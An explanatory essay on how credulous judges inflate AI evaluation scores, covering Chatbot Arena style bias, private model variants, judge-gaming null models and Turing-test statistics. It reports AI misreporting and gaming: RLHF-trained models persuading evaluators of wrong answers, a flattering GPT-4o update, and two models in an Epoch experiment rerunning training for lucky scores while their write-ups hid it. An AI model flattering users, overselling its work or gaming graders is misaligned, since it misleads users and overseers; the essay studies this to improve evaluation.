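In 2024 the people who ran Chatbot Arena had reason to suspect that voters were swayed by how replies looked. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked higher than they expected, and Anthropic's Claude ranked lower. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to separate what a reply says from how it looks.

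They added style features to the Bradley–Terry calculation. The main one was the difference in length between the two replies, divided by their combined length. This gives 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40 tokens, though both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The other features counted headings, bold text and lists. The calculation then estimated how much each feature affected the votes, and how strong each model would look if both replies had the same style.

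Length mattered much more than formatting. With style held equal, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. Some of the original ranking was therefore due to longer answers, or at least to something correlated with length.

A reply that sets out its reasoning step by step is longer and may well be better, so adjusting for length can take away credit the model deserved. Li and colleagues say their analysis is only observational and randomised trials would be needed to settle this. The adjustment also can't correct for features that nobody has thought to measure.

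Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to emojis and tone, using a Google model to sort replies into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, as a 100-point lead would predict. The effect of a positive tone remained strong when the analysis left out formatting. But cheerful models may also be better models, and preferring a certain tone is not always a mistake. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

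Voters can like a friendly reply without being credulous, but they are credulous if they take its friendliness or length as a sign that it is right. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), found that raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Having raters score several qualities separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, considerably improved automated judges' assessments of factual accuracy but made no significant difference to those of paid crowd workers. Perhaps the workers hadn't noticed the errors, rather than choosing style over accuracy.

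Estimates of how often Arena's voters go wrong vary widely. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings for training models, examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one example, the winning reply attributed an invented line to Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. If ties are ignored, two people choosing at random would disagree about half the time, so Surge AI's figure implies that the votes carried almost no information. But the company sells an alternative to amateur voting, and the site's founders had earlier found good agreement between the crowd and expert raters. Random votes would also not have produced such clear differences between models.

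### Llama 4 and the private variants

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and entered one in the ranking as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". It did well, but it was not the version Meta had released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its replies as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Surge AI reports that when someone asked the model the time, it produced bullet points, bold text and emojis without answering.

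The organisers then added the public version, which came 32nd. The two entries shared a name and a maker, so most of the gap presumably came from the tuning. This is a little like GPT-4.5, whose win rate in the three-party test doubled when it had a persona. However, Meta tuned its entry for chat, and someone who wants a chatty companion may be better off with it. The entry's high rank couldn't show how good the released model would be at chat or anything else.

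Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said of Llama 4 that the "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was talking about benchmarks in general, and choosing models this way works just as well when a computer marks the answers.

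Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could enter several variants of a model on the site anonymously, see how users voted and publish only the score of the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models were in the ranking, and they disclosed this.

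Every rating contains some luck, and the best of many ratings usually contains a lot of good luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If a company entered 27 equally good variants with margins like these, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high.

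In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argued that the problem was much smaller. The two copies' margins of error overlapped, as one would expect from identical models. Singh and colleagues had also simulated gains of 50 or even 100 points, but LMArena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated variants differed. It calculated that the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that new votes after the release would gradually erase the gain. It also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to any company.

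LMArena is right that the effect of luck disappears as votes accumulate. But Singh and colleagues also entered two variants of another model, both candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena regards the gain from picking the higher-scoring variant as a benefit, because the site helps companies find their best models. "Best" here means most liked by voters. If a company tests 27 variants and some are merely longer-winded or more flattering, the votes will help it choose one of those, and new votes from the same sort of people will confirm the choice.

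Companies can also train on what voters ask and prefer. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an automated judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show how large the gain would have been with human voters.

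LMArena promised to label scores "provisional" when a company had tested more than ten variants at once, until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies had not addressed companies picking their best score and hiding the rest. In 2026 Arena still tests unreleased models under code names, and a variant joins the public ranking only if its maker decides to release it. Arena earns part of its income by selling evaluations to the companies it ranks, which gives it little reason to make private testing harder, though this doesn't show that the rankings are biased.

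### Training a model on approval

Companies use human approval to train models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies, and the model is trained to produce more of the kinds they rate highly. If the raters can't tell correct replies from ones that only seem correct, the training rewards both equally, and a model can improve its ratings without being right more often.

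In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied models that answered questions and wrote programs. They concluded that an imperfect reward teaches a model to exploit people's weaknesses and to persuade evaluators even when it is wrong. To check whether the imperfect reward was responsible, they trained models with a perfect reward, which gave credit only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test.

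These models did become more accurate, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly, or even fell. On the questions, training had rewarded only the right answer, not the explanation, so most explanations were unconvincing and many evaluators marked the answers "unsure". Evaluators had therefore erred in both directions, favoring models that argued well for wrong answers and missing a real improvement in models that explained themselves badly.

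People still struggle to notice false claims when they talk to current models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for policies in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far listeners changed their minds, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also linked as closely as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learnt a lot. Thirteen averages can't prove that the claims persuaded listeners, but training a model on ratings from people like these would do little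 to favour true claims over false ones.

OpenAI learnt something similar from its own users. On 25 April 2025 it completed an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, agree with their doubts and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

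OpenAI released the update after its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI followed the users' response and later said this had been the wrong decision. The thumbs-up ratings were probably an accurate record of what people enjoyed reading, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence that the model had improved. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

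*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated tests of 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It found that newer models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when users challenge them, but their tendency to praise whatever the user prefers is stronger than in the original study. A user who knows the right answer can catch the first fault. The second is much harder to catch because users can't look up the quality of a poem, for example.

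### When the judge is a program

Paying people to compare replies is slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to do it. These automated judges learnt from human writing and ratings, so they may be swayed by the same things as people. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that both people and models favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also reports that biased data making up less than 1 per cent of the training data could significantly bias a model that scores replies.

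Researchers could correct for the more obvious biases. In AlpacaEval, an automated test, a judge compares a model's reply with one from a standard model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) estimated what the judge would have preferred if both replies had been equally long. This adjustment raised the correlation between the test's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

Later that year Zheng and colleagues, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), beat the corrected test with a "null model", which gave the same irrelevant reply to every question. It had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which put it among the top-ranked models.

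The null model is an even simpler baseline than ELIZA. Suppose a real system wins 90 per cent of its comparisons on the same test, against the null model's 86.5 per cent. The ratio is only 1.04, so we could infer almost nothing from a high score about which of the two had produced it. In practice we would rarely be in doubt, because Zheng and colleagues designed the reply to cheat and a company would have to do the same on purpose. Anyone who read a few of the null model's answers would also notice the trick at once. People and automated judges both favour long, tidy replies, but being fooled by this trick is a weakness of the automated judge.

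Queen and Zou found that automated judges have since become less biased toward longer answers, though some bias remains. But the judges' bias toward their own writing has grown, which is a concern when a company uses its own model to grade its next one. A judge less biased toward length could still give a high score to a reply designed to cheat, so the improvement doesn't prove that Zheng's attack would now fail.

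The high correlation with Chatbot Arena shows only that an automated judge ranks models much as the public does, perhaps for the same bad reasons. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) compared automated judges' preferences with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, and found no correlation. A test can therefore agree almost perfectly with a human-judged evaluation and still be a poor measure of whether replies are true or safe.

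### Scores that need no one's approval

A formal proof, by contrast, is the clearest example of AI output that can be checked without relying on a reader's impression. A checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, however elegantly it is written. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant and decide whether the theorem is interesting, but a generous reader can't make an invalid proof pass. Nor can a generous reader change the result on a benchmark problem with a known answer, or for a program that must pass a set of tests.

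Such scores can still be misleading about what a model can do outside the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. But this is a problem of choosing the right tasks, which sceptical judges wouldn't solve.

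An experiment by Epoch AI shows how much a checked result can differ from a report of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how researchers gave two models 3,000 hours each on specialised processors to invent a new technique for training AI. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent human invention that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

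Readers of the models' own write-ups would have had a better impression. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, much as a company can pick the luckiest of 27 variants. Fable 5 wrote as it worked that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both models described their techniques in detail, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". A careful expert who read only the write-ups might have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the problem by checking the results and reading the models' working.

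The experiment covered a single invention, so it can't show how often models oversell their work. It does suggest that persuasive writing will help a model most in evaluations where graders read its report but don't repeat the experiment it describes.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a different kind of outcome, how much money people donated. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and had each of them talk by text with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional fundraiser or a chatbot that made no appeal. People could then donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude gave 21 pence more on average than those who had heard no appeal. The fundraisers' appeals raised the average donation by less than 7 pence.

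The donors may have been credulous, but that isn't a measurement error here, because the ability being measured is persuasion, and that includes persuading people who believe too easily. The donations don't show that Claude's statements about the charity were true, or that it understood anything about the people it talked to. They also don't show a lasting change. When the researchers offered the same people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

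### Experts, impressions and the opposite error

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that checked answers suit narrow tasks. Much of what people want from AI, such as research papers, is not narrow. Some researchers have sent AI-written papers to blind peer review. Reviewers have little time and often disagree, so a paper can get through because it looks competent and happens to reach a generous reviewer. Others have given AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. These graders were hard to fool because they had spent months on the same questions, but they might also have been too strict with approaches that differed from their own.

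Impressions cannot be checked in this way. After the donation experiment, participants rated their partner on 14 statements covering seven ways of persuading people, and Claude scored higher than the fundraisers on every one. They also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that people who had been convinced gave higher marks for everything. If so, the empathy rating may partly measure the quality of the argument.

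Another of their experiments separates the ELIZA effect from mistaking a program for a person. When they made an AI system write replies as short and as slow as a human debater's, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale but felt 6.8 points less understood by it. An evaluation that used one rating as a proxy for the other would have got the direction of the change wrong. Ratings of how conscious a system seems are even more vulnerable to credulity, because there is no agreed test of consciousness that could show a rating is too high.

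Judges can also make the opposite error and mark work down because they believe a machine produced it. Hiding the author doesn't prevent this if judges guess, and their guesses may be poor. Students in Rathi and colleagues' study mistook real people for machines 42 per cent of the time, but identified the best version of GPT-4 as a machine only 22 per cent of the time. Suppose a grader with the same habits takes ten points off any work she thinks is AI-made. Real people would lose 4.2 points on average and GPT-4 would lose 2.2, so her prejudice against machines would give GPT-4 a two-point advantage.

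It isn't clear how common this prejudice against machine writing is. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but a reader who accepts a machine's argument may still give its essay a lower mark. Automated judges may also have begun to favour human writing. An earlier study found that language models preferred AI-written abstracts to human ones, but Queen and Zou report that this preference has faded in newer models and, on the overall trend, has now reversed. Either the newer models have become prejudiced against machine writing or they have become better at recognising a good abstract, and we can't tell which from their preferences alone.

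## How can an evaluation tell a capable system from a credulous judge?

Researchers can put witnesses of known ability into the same test as the system and see how the same judges score them. This check is useful because researchers can't directly observe why a judge gave a high score.

### A simple bot and real people in the same test

Jones and Bergen did this in their paid two-party test, where judges called ELIZA human in 22 per cent of conversations, GPT-4 in 54 per cent and real people in 67 per cent. If ELIZA's rate counts as 0 and the people's rate as 100, GPT-4's position is

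(54 − 22) / (67 − 22) = 32 / 45 = 71 per cent of the way from ELIZA to people.

This scaling partly corrects for the judges' credulity, because generous judges raise all three rates. It also requires many extra conversations for comparison. Exactly half of the 402 conversations were with ELIZA or real people.

The 71 per cent figure applies only to this test. With about 100 conversations per witness, the true figure could plausibly be from about 45 to 98 per cent. The figure also depends on the choice of bot. If a better simple bot had passed 45 per cent of the time, GPT-4 would be only 41 per cent of the way from that bot to people. It can even exceed 100 per cent. In Rathi and colleagues' study, students who read transcripts from the earlier public test called ELIZA human 15 per cent of the time, people 58 per cent and the best version of GPT-4 78 per cent. This puts GPT-4 at 146 per cent,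 although it can't be more human than a person.

A more basic problem is that the position changes when judges become more or less willing to say "human", even if they get no better or worse at telling machines from people.

### Separating skill from generosity

Signal detection theory measures each of these separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe how the theory helped explain why radiologists disagreed about the same X-rays. One reason was that some radiologists needed less evidence than others before they reported a disease.

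In a two-party test, the theory assumes that each conversation leaves the judge with an impression of how human the witness is. Some people seem more human than others, so the impressions they leave form a bell curve (a normal distribution). The impressions a machine leaves form another curve, usually with a lower average. The judge says "human" whenever the impression is above some threshold.

Let *H* be the share of humans judged human and *F* the share of machines judged human. The function *z* turns a share into a distance from the average in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. It is 0 for 50 per cent, positive above that and negative below. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages:

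*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Bias, written *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages:

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

A *d′* of 0 means judges can't tell machines from people at all. A negative *c* means they lean towards "human", and a positive *c* means they lean towards "machine". The values for Jones and Bergen's judges are as follows.

| Witness | Judged human | *z* | *d′* | *c* |
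|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 0.44 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.10 | 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34 | −(0.44 + 0.10) / 2 = −0.27 |
| ELIZA | 22% | −0.77 | 0.44 + 0.77 = 1.21 | −(0.44 − 0.77) / 2 = 0.17 |

The judges were much better at telling ELIZA from people than at telling GPT-4 from people. GPT-4's 0.34 is an estimate, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7.

On its own, *c* doesn't measure credulity. If it did, the same pool of judges would be credulous about GPT-4 and suspicious of ELIZA. They could hardly have used a different threshold for each, since no judge knew which witness she had. The threshold was 0.44 standard deviations below the average person in both cases. *c* changed because the midpoint did, from 0.61 below the average person with ELIZA to 0.17 below with GPT-4. *c* can still compare two groups of judges who met the same witnesses. The share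 of real people that judges accept as human is a simpler guide to credulity, as long as the human witnesses stay the same.

The next table shows what happens if judges keep the same sensitivity but change their threshold. The middle row comes from the real test, and the other two are calculated from it.

| Judges | People judged human | GPT-4 judged human | ELIZA judged human | GPT-4's position between ELIZA and people |
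|---|---|---|---|---|
| More suspicious | 45% | 32% | 9% | 64% |
| Actual | 67% | 54% | 22% | 71% |
| More credulous | 92% | 86% | 58% | 82% |

In every row, *d′* is 0.34 for GPT-4 and 1.21 for ELIZA. But with the credulous judges, ELIZA passes in more than half of its conversations and GPT-4's position rises by 11 points, even though neither program has changed.

The calculation needs no extra data once a test has human witnesses, but Stanislaw and Todorov explain that *d′* is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide. They add that yes-or-no verdicts can't show whether this is so. Confidence ratings can, because each level of confidence acts as a separate threshold. In small tests, a share may also be 0 or 100 per cent, which makes *z* infinite. A common remedy is to add half a verdict to each count and one to each total. If none of 20 judges called ELIZA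 human, *F* would then be 0.5 / 21, or 2.4 per cent.

A high *d′* also doesn't show that a machine lacks ability, since perfect spelling can give it away.

### Making the judge choose

In a three-party test the judge compares two impressions and picks the stronger, so she needs no threshold. A difference between two varying impressions varies more than either of them, by a factor of √2, and the formula has to allow for this:

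*d′* = √2 × *z*(accuracy)

Judges chose ELIZA over a real person in 23 per cent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, so their accuracy was 77 per cent and *d′* was 1.41 × 0.74, or about 1.04. The two-party figure, from a different group of judges, was close at 1.21, which predicts 80 per cent accuracy in a forced choice.

For GPT-4.5 with a persona, accuracy was only 27 per cent, which gives a *d′* of about −0.87. Judges who couldn't tell the model from the human would have had a *d′* of about 0. These judges could tell them apart but usually took the model for the human, which fits the idea that they shared a mistaken picture of how people write.

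Forced choice needs a live human witness for every game, and the judge must divide her time between two conversations. It also can't show how many machines the same judges would accept as human in ordinary life, where nobody supplies a person for comparison. It removes the threshold but not every bias. When GPT-4 acted as a judge in an experiment in *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), it tended to choose whichever answer came first. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring either witness.

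### Was there anything to notice?

A *d′* near zero may mean that the machine writes just like a person, or only that the judges are missing real differences. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a study of a Turing test in Finnish, makes the same point about identification rates. In 36 completed games, its judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few verdicts, their true accuracy when they did decide could be anywhere from about 35 to 68 per cent, so even the conclusion that they did no better than chance is uncertain.

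Zhao and colleagues separated the two explanations by using a simple statistical model as a judge alongside people. People and GPT-5 had answered the same questions about characters in short stories, and 1,920 human judges each saw one pair of answers. Some had to find the human's answer, and the others the AI's. The statistical model, trained on 12 features of the writing, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, identified the source correctly 92.5 per cent of the time.

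The human judges did far worse. Their *d′* was 0.77 when they looked for the AI and 0.27 when they looked for the human, on a scale about 1.4 times larger than that of the forced-choice figures above. GPT-5 as a judge scored about 2 on both tasks, so the text contained differences that most people missed. The human judges still gave weight to length, which had distinguished GPT-4 from humans but did not distinguish GPT-5.

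This method needs many labelled examples, and it can find differences that don't affect quality, such as one set of answers using more commas. GPT-5 also had no instruction to imitate a person for each answer, and doing so might have hidden some of these features. Still, the experiment shows why finding that judges could not tell the answers apart is a weaker result than showing that nobody could have.

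### What judges should know before they start

Judges need to know how many of the witnesses are machines. Jones and Bergen told the judges in their two-party test that they would meet either a human or an AI, but didn't give the proportions. Three-quarters of the judges met a machine.

According to lecture slides from New York University, the best threshold lies above the midpoint by the natural logarithm of the odds that a witness is a machine, divided by *d′*. If half the witnesses in a test are people and half are ELIZA, a judge with the *d′* of 1.21 worked out above will get the most verdicts right by calling ELIZA human 27 per cent of the time and people human 73 per cent. If three-quarters are ELIZA, the odds are 3 to 1, the threshold moves up by 1.10 / 1.21 = 0.91, and an equally skilled judge should call ELIZA human only 7 per cent of the time and people human 38 per cent. The real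 judges' rates of 22 and 67 per cent are closer to the first pair, so perhaps they assumed an even split.

Payment affects the threshold in the same way. A judge who earns three times as much for spotting a machine as for recognising a person should also raise her threshold by 0.91. Researchers should therefore pay the same bonus for both kinds of correct verdict, unless they want to study a situation where one kind of mistake is worse than the other. According to the NYU slides, the effects of odds and payments on real people don't simply add up as they do in the formula, so measuring *H* and *F* is safer than predicting them.

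Researchers can also vary the stated proportion. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models judged German texts and the prompt put the share of AI texts at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. If signal detection theory describes the judges correctly, this should change their bias but not *d′*. The check takes little work, and a test with human judges could include it by giving different groups different proportions, as long as each group is told the truth.

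### Questioning a witness and reading about one

A judge who can ask anything may find weaknesses that a fixed set of questions would miss. Rathi and colleagues compared people who had questioned witnesses live with students who only read the transcripts. Each student read 50 conversations from a set of 500 from the public two-party test, half with people and half with machines. The live questioners had been right 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 48.6 per cent for the readers.

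The loss was not the same for every machine. The published rates give these values of *d′*:

| Machine | Live questioners | Transcript readers |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Best version of GPT-4 | 0.41 | −0.57 |

People who read the transcripts could distinguish ELIZA from people as well as the questioners could, but they did worse than chance with GPT-4. This may be because ELIZA's faults are obvious in any transcript, while finding GPT-4's takes a well-chosen question. The readers also couldn't see how long a witness took to answer.

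The two groups differed in more than their task. The questioners came from social media and chose to play, while the readers were psychology students earning course credit. A cleaner experiment would assign people at random to question or to read, and would fix the length of the conversations. The readers were less accurate with longer transcripts, probably because questioners had ended the easiest conversations early.

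Free questioning makes systems harder to compare because each witness faces different questions. One solution is to have judges talk freely first, and then have researchers put the most revealing questions to every witness.

### Training, money and time

Rathi and colleagues' readers became more accurate as they worked through their 50 transcripts, though nobody told them which of their judgments were right. Many said they had stopped looking for formal grammar and started looking for forced slang. Practice with feedback might help more. The students in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) completed a short tutorial and practice items before judging 20 dialogues, ten with a human in the patient's role and ten with a program answering the same doctor's remarks.

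Trained judges are no longer a sample of the public, so their verdicts can't show how often ordinary people would take a system for human. Training can also go out of date, because judges trained on last year's models may learn to recognise only those models. Zhao and colleagues' judges relied on length as if they had learnt to recognise GPT-4. The practice items therefore have to come from several systems, including at least one simple bot that isn't ELIZA.

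Another option is to look for people who are already good at telling humans from machines. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) calculated *d′* for each participant to check whether a poor average was hiding some able judges. But some people may score well by luck. If 100 people with no ability each judged ten humans and ten machines, about five would have a *d′* above 0.9. Anyone chosen this way should therefore have to do well again with new witnesses.

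In their strict test, Rahimov and colleagues paid judges 50 cents for taking part and another 50 for a correct answer, and the human witness received the same bonus if the judge was right. Paying the witness is sensible, because a person who jokes or sulks makes any machine look better. Judges' accuracy corresponded to a *d′* of 0.78 when the model had a persona and 2.10 when it didn't, though from only 31 and 29 games. Their easy test had no human witnesses, so it has no *d′*. Rahimov and colleagues admit that the bonus may have encouraged some judges to guess strategically.

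More time seems to help judges who can ask questions. Among paid workers in Jones and Bergen's three-party tests, *d′* rose from 0.87 to 1.35 for ELIZA, and from −0.54 to −0.21 for LLaMa with a persona, when the limit went from five to 15 minutes. It is doubtful that longer conversations help judges who only read them. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who compared written group discussions did not do significantly better with longer ones, and they were close to chance with 16 posts.

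Replacing the human judges with AI models would be cheaper than any of this, but models can also mistake machines for people. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that nine models judging spoken conversations were right 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 per cent for people. Several of the models called most conversations human, while another was strongly biased towards answering "machine". GPT-5 did much better with written answers. Because model judges vary this much, researchers have to measure *H* and *F* for them as they would for people.

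### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

The most demanding Turing test rules agreed in advance are probably those of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who says that a machine will pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who says that none will. Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000 and reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed by the chatbot Eugene Goostman.

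Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The judges must not know the human witnesses, either personally or by reputation. All four witnesses may invent a life story. The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
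2. Each judge ranks the four witnesses from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The second condition protects against a judge who calls everyone human, because she still has to rank the witnesses. Two hours is also plenty of time to exhaust a simple bot's replies.

Three judges are very few, however. A machine with a 30 per cent chance of fooling each judge would meet the first condition in about 22 per cent of trials, and at least once in three trials about half the time. Each session has at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil or a member of the organising committee can also call extra sessions before 2029 if they find the money, so a machine could have several attempts. The committee could fix these problems by adding judges and deciding beforehand how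 many passes are enough. It could also add ELIZA as a fifth witness, which would take another six hours per trial but would show whether a simple bot could fool the same judges.

### Controls for ratings of ability

In many evaluations, human judges rate how good an answer is instead of guessing who wrote it. The same ideas apply to these evaluations, with sound answers in place of people and wrong answers in place of machines.

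| Control | What it controls | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong answers | Graders who approve of almost anything | An expert has to write each error and check it | Errors that are more persuasive than the planted ones |
| Sham system | Credit for a confident tone or safe generalities | More answers to grade | Whether a real system earned its extra marks by being right |
| Matched style | Credit for length, layout and cheerfulness | Editing every answer without changing its meaning | Persuasive content; it may also remove useful clarity |
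| Blind expert grading | Ignorance of the subject, and prejudice for or against machines | Expensive hours | Mistakes that experts share or have no time to check |
| Checking the outcome | Everything that depends on a grader's opinion | Slow, and sometimes impossible | Qualities that leave no outcome to check |

Evaluators can calculate *d′* for a grader by planting errors in some of the answers. A grader who approves 90 per cent of sound answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones has a *d′* of 1.03, while one who approves 60 per cent of sound answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones has a *d′* of 1.09. The two are about equally good at telling sound answers from wrong ones, but the same system will look far better when the first one grades it.

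A sham system is the equivalent of ELIZA for ratings. RANDOM-PARRY, which replied at random, and the null model, which always gave the same reply, were both shams. A useful sham should be plausible, because rejecting gibberish shows very little about a grader.

Evaluators can match answers on content as well as style. Zhao and colleagues kept only answers that had received full marks, so judges couldn't identify the human by looking for mistakes. Preference rankings can similarly adjust for style statistically after the votes are in. If an editor matches the style before the vote, nobody has to estimate how much a heading affected the votes.

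### A worked plan for medical advice

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model gives sound written advice about how urgently patients need care. Doctors might approve an answer because it is right or because it is fluent. The following plan is meant to tell these reasons apart, and its results are invented.

1. The researchers collect 200 anonymised cases in which the illness later became clear. Before anyone writes an answer, three doctors with the full records agree how urgently each patient needed care.
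2. Each case gets four answers. One is the model's, and one is by a doctor and confirmed as sound by the panel. The third is a copy of the doctor's answer with one serious error planted in it. The fourth comes from a simple bot that matches the patient's main complaint to a stock leaflet.
3. An editor gives all 800 answers the same length and layout, and a doctor checks that their meaning has survived.
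4. Twenty other doctors grade 40 answers each, with no two from the same case. At three minutes an answer, this takes 40 hours in total.
5. The graders know that a quarter of the answers contain a planted error and that others may contain errors of their own. They say whether each answer is safe to send and how confident they are, and at the end they guess who or what wrote it. They earn the same bonus for approving a confirmed answer as for rejecting a planted error.

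| Answers | Approved |
|---|---|
| Doctors' confirmed answers | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| The same answers with a planted error | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Leaflet bot | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Model | 160 of 200 (80%) |

The graders' *d′* is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53, so they do much better than chance, but they miss two in five serious errors. A leaflet bot that barely uses the question scores 55 per cent, which makes the model's 80 per cent less impressive.

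If graders approve the model's sound answers as often as the doctors' and its wrong answers as often as the planted errors, the share of its answers that are sound is

(80 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 80 per cent.

The leaflet bot's share is 30 per cent. The same calculation put GPT-4 at 71 per cent of the way from ELIZA to people, but this scale runs from answers known to be wrong to answers known to be right, so the result has a meaning outside the test.

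The panel's decisions then provide a check that needs no grader. Suppose the model judged the urgency correctly in only 140 cases, or 70 per cent. The graders approved 126 of those 140 answers, or 90 per cent, as expected. But they also approved 34 of the 60 wrong answers, or 57 per cent, compared with 40 per cent of the planted errors. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time.

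So the graders accepted the model's own mistakes more often than the planted ones. The model may have argued well for its wrong conclusions, or the planted errors may have been too easy to spot, because an altered sentence can clash with the rest of an answer. Either way, 57 per cent is the better figure for correcting the grades on anything the records can't settle, such as whether an explanation of side effects was sound.

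Doctors' approval doesn't show what patients would do with the advice. In a second stage, members of the public could read a case as if it were their own, receive advice from the model or the leaflet bot, and decide where to go for help. The researchers would record participants' satisfaction and whether they chose correctly. If the model increased satisfaction but not the share of correct choices, it would have pleased people without helping them choose. The researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 60 to 70 per cent.

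The plan still uses written cases, whereas real patients leave things out. It is also too small to find rare but dangerous answers. Even if none of the model's 200 answers put a life at risk, the true rate of such answers could be as high as about 1.5 per cent.
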